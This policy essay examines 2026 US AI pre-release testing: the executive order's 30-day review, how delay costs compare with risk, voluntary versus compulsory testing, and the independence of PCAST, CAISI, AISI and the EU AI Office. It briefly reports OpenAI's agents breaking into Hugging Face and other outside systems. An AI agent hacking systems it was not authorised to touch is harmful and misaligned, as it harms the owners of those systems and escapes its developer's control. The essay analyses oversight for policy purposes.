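Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the text that night, once he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

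| | May draft | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Whom the drafters consult at Commerce | The director of NIST | The Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models are covered | The director of the NSA | The director of the NSA |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |

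*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes only the first two differences. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vice President JD Vance's counsel, thought Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". Industry officials had asked for 14 days, so 30 days was a compromise.

Sacks may have had more influence on the earlier drafts. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said he had secured the voluntary approach when others wanted mandatory testing, and had pushed with another official for the clause against licensing. Both provisions were already in the May draft, so he must have won those arguments before the cancelled ceremony. The shorter review is the only clear gain from the delay.

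Sacks praised the signed order. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes his argument that the text expressly forbids a new licensing system.

None of the published accounts mentions an estimate of how much risk the longer review would have removed, or how much business it would have cost. Under the formula, if a 30-day delay costs 1 and a 90-day delay costs 3, the cut-off for holding a model back rises from about 2% to nearly 6%. But testers might find more problems in 90 days, which would make the longer wait more worthwhile.

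The formal science advice system played little visible part in the decision. Sacks objected in a phone call, and the administration did not commission a PCAST report on AI risk until October.

### Does testing slow a race that must be won?

According to Kahn, Sacks believes that the race with China may be existential and that any federal regulation would make America fall behind. Vance took a milder position in the week of the cancelled signing, saying that Trump wanted to win the AI race "against all other countries in the world" but that the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation.

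The size of the American lead gives a rough idea of how much a delay might matter. In July 2026, CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. If American developers released their models 90 days later and Chinese developers didn't, the American lead would shrink by about half. A 30-day delay would shrink it by about a sixth.

This loss would not automatically grow with each new model. If every release is 30 days late, the whole schedule moves back by 30 days. The gap would keep shrinking only if reviews also slowed development of the next model. They might slow it a little, because developers would get revenue and customer feedback later, but a developer can keep training its next model while the government tests the current one.

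The claim that a rival would do the harm anyway is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If criminals can download a Chinese model that hacks almost as well, holding back an American one prevents few attacks. But a Chinese release would not have caused OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. For accidents like that, the share of harm that a rival would cause anyway could be close to zero, and the cut-off would stay near 2%.

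Competition can also lead companies to take more risks. Suppose two American developers have similar models with a 5% chance of being dangerous, and each expects the other to cause 80% of the harm anyway. Both release, because 5% is below the 9% cut-off at which each would wait. If the government made both wait, it would risk losing 2 from the delay to avoid a loss of 50, so the cut-off would be 2/52, or about 4%. Since 5% is above that, both should wait. A rule that covers all competitors can therefore justify more caution than any one company would choose.

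The US government can impose such a rule on American developers but not on Chinese ones, so it would need an agreement with China. WIRED reported that Bessent had been waiting for the administration to settle its own policy before exploring talks with China about a similar framework. Sacks feared the order would hurt America in the race, but it may also have made limits on that race easier to negotiate.

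### What testing costs

Government testing costs very little compared with building frontier models. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026, 3,000 times CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million. That comparison leaves out the developers' own spending on tests, but money is not the main obstacle to testing.

Delays are harder to judge, since there are no good public figures for how long CAISI's evaluations have delayed releases. Some evaluations probably caused no delay, because a developer can share a model with CAISI while its own staff are still testing it.

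A shortage of testers could slow reviews. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. A team that could test only one at a time would have about 15 days for each. Frazier and Rozenshtein question whether CAISI has the resources for such a queue. Hiring more testers would reduce the delay fairly cheaply without shortening the tests.

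Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who has advised a Senate committee on AI policy, called testing the most capable models before release a "reasonable idea". But she told Binkley and O'Brien that slow government scrutiny could come at a "very large cost to innovation and speed of development".

The lack of a settled process also hurts companies. The export controls of June 2026 kept Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days, more than half the maximum review period in Trump's order. By the end of that month, some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). They had counted on Trump to leave them alone and now faced rules they couldn't predict.

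### Does testing build the trust that adoption needs?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House in September 2026, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly argue that customers such as large companies and power grid operators may hesitate to use a new model if they can't tell what risks come with it.

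The public is worried about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents feared AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a May poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so its wording may have encouraged that answer, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll also found widespread concern.

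These polls show that people want AI to be tested, but not whether testing would lead them to use it more. Customers' behavior would be better evidence, for instance if hospitals adopted independently tested models faster than untested ones.

Tests can build trust only among people who know the results, and the US government now keeps most of its results private. The current US system therefore delays releases without giving most customers much more reason to trust the models.

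### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, which was partly true. By May 2026, five leading developers had testing agreements with CAISI, and Anthropic had chosen to restrict access to Mythos. On June 2, the White House wrote that overseeing all new models would be "government overreach" with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

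Voluntary tests may miss the developers that most need testing. Suppose five careful developers each have a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model, and one careless developer has a 10% chance. If only the careful ones volunteer, the government tests five of the six companies, but those five account for only a third of the expected dangerous releases. Volunteering also puts the careful developers at a disadvantage, because they release their models later than a competitor that stays out.

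The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness. Its signatories promised, among other things, to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. Sacks presented the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If so, a company can take part in testing and still ignore its own staff's warnings.

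Support for compulsory testing cuts across party lines. Days before the cancelled signing, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the President to have powerful models tested and approved before release. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). India's IT ministry has moved towards binding guardrails, although it earlier favoured innovation over restraint. The EU already has binding duties for frontier models, but it has delayed its rules for high-risk systems.

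Officials could use compulsory testing unfairly, which is a good reason to hesitate over it. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought even the voluntary order gave the NSA's director so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Kahn reports that the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies but had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

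But that happened without a testing law, so avoiding one does not prevent arbitrary treatment. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another opponent of heavy regulation, called the June order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that the choice is between writing rules carefully now and writing them in a panic after an attack. The export controls on Anthropic, ten days after the order, are some evidence for their view. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would address more of Londoño's concern than a voluntary scheme with secret criteria.

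The administration has also considered letting companies regulate themselves under official supervision. In the summer of 2026, it circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation covering developers of the most advanced models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Such a body could make a careless company follow its rules if companies had to join and couldn't easily weaken those rules.

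### From "safety" to "security"

The names of the testing institutes have changed along with this debate. In 2025, Britain's institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American institute replaced it with "Standards and Innovation". The American institute's mandate now concentrates on risks to national security.

Supporters see this as the same work with a clearer focus. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the American change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Later events partly support this view, since CAISI signed more testing agreements and Britain's AISI still studies loss of control over AI.

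Critics of the change can point to harms that now get less attention, such as bias. If a model wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants because of their ethnicity, a tester concerned with safety would include that harm in *L*, but one concerned only with security would not. Putting "innovation" in the American body's name also made *C* part of the tester's own concern. Governments made these value judgements about what to consider before testing began.

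A focus on security also makes secrecy easier to justify. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so the instruction may have had exceptions or not yet taken effect.

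Presenting AI testing as a security measure has probably helped it survive in Washington. Sixteen months after revoking Biden's order on AI safety, Trump signed his own testing order as a cybersecurity measure. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed it but told the Associated Press that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

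## How independent are the advisers and the testers?

None of the American, British or European bodies is fully independent. Most known members of PCAST have money in companies that AI policy could help or hurt. Officials have reportedly asked CAISI's staff to report to a White House office. Britain's AISI doesn't take developers' money, but it needs their permission to test unreleased models. The EU can legally demand access but has few people to use it. There is no public evidence that any of these ties has changed a test result, but the US government now publishes so little that outsiders would struggle to notice if one had.

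### Jasanoff and Pielke on science advice

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the outside scientists who advised two American regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration. The title refers to these advisers, because people sometimes call regulatory agencies the fourth branch of government.

Jasanoff found that the line between science and policy was seldom clear in advance and that advisers and agencies negotiated it as they went along, although regulators usually say that scientists establish the facts and officials then make policy. She calls this negotiation "boundary work", a term from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn. Advisers answer the questions that count as scientific and officials answer those that count as policy, so both have a reason to argue about how a question is classified.

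One of her cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the EPA proposed banning it because of studies linking it to cancer in animals. The EPA's scientific panel thought the studies were too poor to support the agency's risk estimate, and the EPA put off the ban. The panel gave a scientific opinion, but how good the evidence must be before a government acts is also a policy question, because people keep eating the apples while researchers do better studies. How many tries to allow in a hacking test is likewise both a scientific question and a policy question.

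Jasanoff found that advice held up best when a committee could negotiate the line between science and policy with the agency and still satisfy other scientists, so she did not conclude that advisers should stay out of policy. Their advice should produce "serviceable truth", knowledge that scientists can accept and officials can act on without making the people at risk wait for certainty.

Roger Pielke, a political scientist, pays more attention to what an adviser is trying to do. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he describes four roles. Suppose a minister is worried that a new model will help criminals attack hospitals:

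- A **pure scientist** publishes research on how models find software flaws and leaves the minister to make use of it.
- A **science arbiter** answers the minister's factual questions, such as how many of 40 practice networks the model broke into.
- An **issue advocate** argues for one course of action, such as blocking the model or releasing it immediately.
- An **honest broker** sets out the range of choices, including stronger safeguards or early access for hospitals, and explains what each would probably do.

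Pielke considers all four roles legitimate. He objects to "stealth" advocates, who present the policy they prefer as if science required it. He also thinks a group with varied views makes a better honest broker than one person, who is likely to overlook some options.

On both accounts, advisers can have interests and opinions and still be useful. It matters more whether other experts can check their work and whether the advisers are open about what they want.

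### What PCAST's members have at stake

In March 2026, Buntz (2026) examined the council's first 13 members and concluded that all of them had a financial stake in AI.

| Members | Main interest |
|---|---|
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) | Their companies sell the chips that run AI |
| Sergey Brin (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Their companies develop frontier models |
| Larry Ellison, Safra Catz (Oracle) | Oracle has an AI infrastructure deal with OpenAI worth over $300 billion in five years |
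| Michael Dell (Dell) | His company had over $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers |
| Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam | They invest in AI companies |
| Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard | Their nuclear and fusion companies hope to power data centres |
| David Friedberg | He invests in farming and biotechnology companies |
| John Martinis | He co-founded a quantum computing company |

The claim is weakest for Martinis, the only academic, and not very strong for Friedberg. But most of the others have large, direct interests. Nvidia got nearly 90% of its $216 billion in annual revenue from data centres and AI. Brin, Dell, Ellison, Huang and Zuckerberg were together worth $874 billion at the end of March.

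These interests don't all favour weak rules. Google and Meta could afford compulsory testing more easily than a start-up could, so a strict law might protect them from competition. But a limit on the compute used in training would probably hurt Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and Dell.

Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed the White House accord in September, and Andreessen's firm has invested in two other signatories, OpenAI and xAI. In the report it is preparing on AI risk, the council will therefore have to assess companies that some of its members run or partly own. However, Fortune (2026) noted that two leading AI executives, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, were not on the list of members.

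The harshest criticism came from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government. Its *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) argues that the council lets executives lobby the President without lobbyists. It points out that Andreessen gave $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports the AI industry. Co-chair David Sacks disclosed 449 AI investments when he joined the administration.

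Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists similarly complained that nearly every member has "a direct financial stake" in the policies the council advises on. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) quotes her and adds that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. None of this proves that any member has given dishonest advice. The council also cannot make decisions, so its advice would benefit a company only if the President or Congress acted on it.

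### Later changes to the council

In late May, Trump appointed Pam Bondi, who had left her job as attorney general in early April, to the presidential tech council, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a post that appears in MLex's *Former US AI czar welcomes Pam Bondi to presidential tech council* (2026), Sacks welcomed her as the best person to advise the President on "legal and regulatory barriers" and complained that state legislatures had put up hurdles to winning the AI race.

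That is issue advocacy in Pielke's sense. Sacks had decided that state rules were an obstacle before the council had published any study of whether they made AI safer. He was at least open about it, and Bondi, a former attorney general, knows more about the law than a chip designer does. But her appointment did nothing to fill the council's gaps in biosecurity or testing.

Huang's position is less certain. He resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 and returned on the 23rd. Trump said the company's board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). Critics of the council mostly worry that executives influence the President, but an executive who owes his job partly to the President may also find it hard to give him unwelcome advice.

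Huang's security clearance ended when he resigned, and the government had not restored it by December 4 (CBS News, *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance*, 2026). Without it, he could not read classified evidence for the council's risk report. It was unclear in early December whether he was still a member. If nobody has left and nobody else has joined, the council has 14 members besides its two co-chairs.

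### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

Federal law allows people with a stake in AI to advise on it, within limits that depend on their legal status. The government usually treats outside experts it appoints for their own knowledge as "special government employees". Such an adviser may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, according to NIH's *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees*. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* explains that this rule comes from a criminal statute.

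Training material from the Department of Agriculture says the conflict-of-interest laws generally don't cover people who sit on a committee to represent an interest group. PCAST's outside members are probably special government employees rather than representatives, because the President appointed them as individuals.

Even then, the rule leaves a large gap for a council like this one. It covers a "particular matter", such as a contract, a licence or a regulation aimed at one industry, but not broad policy that affects a large and varied group of people. Huang would have to stay out of a discussion about an export licence for Nvidia, but he could probably help write a general report on how AI threatens power grids. A proposal to test all frontier models is harder to classify, since it would directly affect only a handful of companies. The official who appointed an adviser can also waive the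 rule if the government's need for that person outweighs the conflict.

Special government employees on advisory committees normally have to disclose their finances. CDC's *Ethics and Confidential Financial Disclosure*, which covers the health agency's own committees, requires members to file a report every year before they may give advice. Ethics officials read these reports, but the public usually can't. Buntz had to rely on Bloomberg, Forbes and company filings, and found no reliable current figures for three of the 13.

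The EU's scientific panel publishes more about its members and bars them from working for an AI provider, so Zuckerberg could not sit on it. American law requires the membership of advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, but courts have rarely enforced this.

### Does industry know the technology best?

The administration has said little in public to defend its choices. Michael Kratsios, the other co-chair, wrote that the council "unites America's brightest minds", according to Scientific American (2026). There is a stronger case for including industry members.

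The companies that build frontier models know things about them that few academics have had the chance to learn. Brin returned to Google in 2023 to lead its work on AI. Huang and Su understand how quickly computing power is growing, which matters for a compute threshold. DeWitte runs a nuclear company, so he should know how to convince a regulator that a technology is safe before it is switched on.

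Some critics also understate the members' scientific credentials. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, complained of "minimal experience in science, research, or policy" in *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026). Yet by the article's own count, four members have PhDs. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the National Academy of Engineering, which elects leading engineers.

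But the government can get this knowledge without giving industry nearly all the seats. It could call executives as witnesses or, as earlier presidents did, appoint companies' research heads. Research heads are closer to the technical work and usually own less of the company. Under Biden, 20 of the council's 30 members belonged to the National Academies, according to Rock-Torcivia. Taylor says Biden's White House emphasised the range of their fields, including immunology, ecology and cybersecurity. An immunologist would be useful on a report that covers biosecurity.

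The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) reviewed the literature in 2015 and found that the evidence that strict ethics rules would drive technical experts away from government was generally anecdotal. The rules may still deter some people, particularly those who would have to sell shares, but that is a weak reason to accept a council on which almost everyone has a conflict of interest.

Every president's council reflects that president's priorities to some extent, as Deborah Stine, who worked for Obama's council, told the journal *Science*. The risk report will be a fairer test of this council than its membership list. A report that described compulsory testing as one option and estimated its costs and benefits could be honest brokering even if the members recommended against such testing. If the report omitted that option, readers would have good reason to suspect that the members' interests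 had influenced it.

### CAISSI's line to the White House

The question about CAISSI is whether politicians, rather than companies, could influence its findings. On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, carried by ABC News, relied on two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked not to be named, to protect people still working there.

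The article does not say which office it was or what reporting to it involves. A weekly phone call about progress would be much less worrying than sending every draft for approval. The White House has neither confirmed nor denied the story, but two informed sources are enough to take it seriously.

Critics fear that the arrangement will politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that being close to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The article gives no example of an altered finding or extra money.

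CAISI was never as independent as a court, since the Commerce Secretary oversees it and answers to the President. But communicating informally with the White House could bypass the NIST managers who would normally defend a result.

Officials could change a report's message without falsifying any data. In the earlier example, a model was expected to break into about 4 of 40 practice networks with one try at each, and about 26 with ten tries at each. Suppose a White House official asked for the one-try score in the summary and the ten-try score in an appendix. A hospital manager who read only the summary would think the model was much safer than it is.

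Jasanoff's account suggests being careful about who makes which decisions. The White House can reasonably decide which dangers CAISSI should look at first and how much risk the country should accept. Testers are better placed to decide which score best represents what a model can do. When the reporting is informal, there may be no record of who chose the score, and other scientists can't question the choice because the centre has stopped publishing its reports.

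British experience supports part of the argument for closeness. Burnham quoted AISI's letter to MPs the day after its directors sent it, but he also published the letter, so anyone could compare his words with it. CAISSI could have similar access with less risk if its staff wrote down their findings before political officials saw them and published whatever was not classified.

### Testers who need a developer's permission

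Taxpayers fund AISI, so a developer can't cut its budget. But a developer can refuse to hand over its next model. If AISI published a harsh report on one model, it might lose early access to several later ones. That risk could lead testers to soften a sentence or accept a shorter test, perhaps without quite noticing.

So far there is little sign that this has silenced AISI, though the public can't tell what it has left out. AISI has published several findings that embarrassed developers and reported its own agents' attacks on outsiders.

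The EU's AI Office has a legal right to the model, so a company can't punish it by withdrawing cooperation.

| | Britain's AISI | EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for it | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Can it insist on access? | No | Yes, through the Commission's powers |
| Can outside scientists force a decision? | No | Yes, by sending a qualified alert |
| Rules on its experts' interests | Civil service rules | EU staff rules, and separate rules for the scientific panel |
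| Main weakness | A developer, or Washington, can stop cooperation | Few staff, and heavy reliance on what developers report |

The EU's formal safeguards are clearly better, but AISI has tested many more frontier models. Until the AI Office hires more testers, it will depend on developers for information even though it doesn't need their permission.

Private evaluators are the least independent, since a developer often decides whether they get access to the model, how much they are paid and what they may publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of an outside evaluator's evidence, and Liam Byrne raised the redactions with Burnham. A company may have good reasons to redact, such as keeping security details from attackers, but readers can't judge those reasons without seeing the missing text.

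### Outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark

Mingyan Liu at the Federation of American Scientists has made the most detailed American proposal for more independence. Liu would have federally funded research and development centres check the NSA's use of its own classified standard. These centres are organisations outside the civil service that do long-term research for one or more agencies. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and parts of MITRE and IDA.

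The process would work roughly like this:

1. The Defense Department designates qualified centres as assessors.
2. A centre checks the evaluation of a model, using staff and buildings already suited to secret work.
3. Government officials with security clearances make the final decision.

Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme that checks cloud computing services before federal agencies use them. An outside assessor does the checking there too, and the government decides. But cloud companies hire and pay their own assessors, whereas the research centres work under government contracts that restrict outside work. They would not need money from the developers whose models they assessed.

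This would make the assessors independent of AI companies. They would be much less independent of the NSA, because it belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose them and already gives them contracts. Liu treats their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would save time, but they would also give a centre a reason not to tell an important customer that its benchmark was badly designed. A sponsor outside the Defense Department would help, as would a right to report disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees.

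The extra step would take time and money. Liu thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and secure buildings. That is plausible for a review of the benchmark itself, which might happen a few times a year. Checking each model within the 30 days the executive order allows would be harder, especially if several developers submitted models in the same month.

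She also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function. A hospital network might qualify because many patients depend on it and it can keep the model secure, even if it has never bought anything from the developer. Rejected applicants would know what to improve, and outsiders could check whether officials had favoured friends.

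This second idea would be easier to carry out and has few drawbacks. But neither idea would give the government a right to test a model, because the framework would still be voluntary. Neither would protect CAISI's findings from the White House.

### Other ways to protect advice and tests

Congress could give CAISI more protection by putting it in statute, as the Great American AI Act draft would have done. A fixed term for the director would make it harder to dismiss them over an unwelcome result. The simplest protection would be a rule requiring the centre to publish its unclassified findings by a set date. Officials would then have to break the rule openly to suppress a finding.

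The government already has an alternative to PCAST for advice. The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that produce expert reports, often at the request of federal agencies. They depend on the government for much of their funding, but the President doesn't choose their members. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists their recent work, including a report on the benefits and risks of AI in biotechnology and a rapid study of AI and cybersecurity. These overlap with two of the three subjects in PCAST's risk report, so readers will be able to compare the council's conclusions with the Academies'.

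The President could also make PCAST more balanced without removing anyone. At least eight of its 24 seats appear to be free, even if both co-chairs take up seats. That is enough to add specialists in biosecurity, cyber defence and AI testing who own no part of the companies they would assess.
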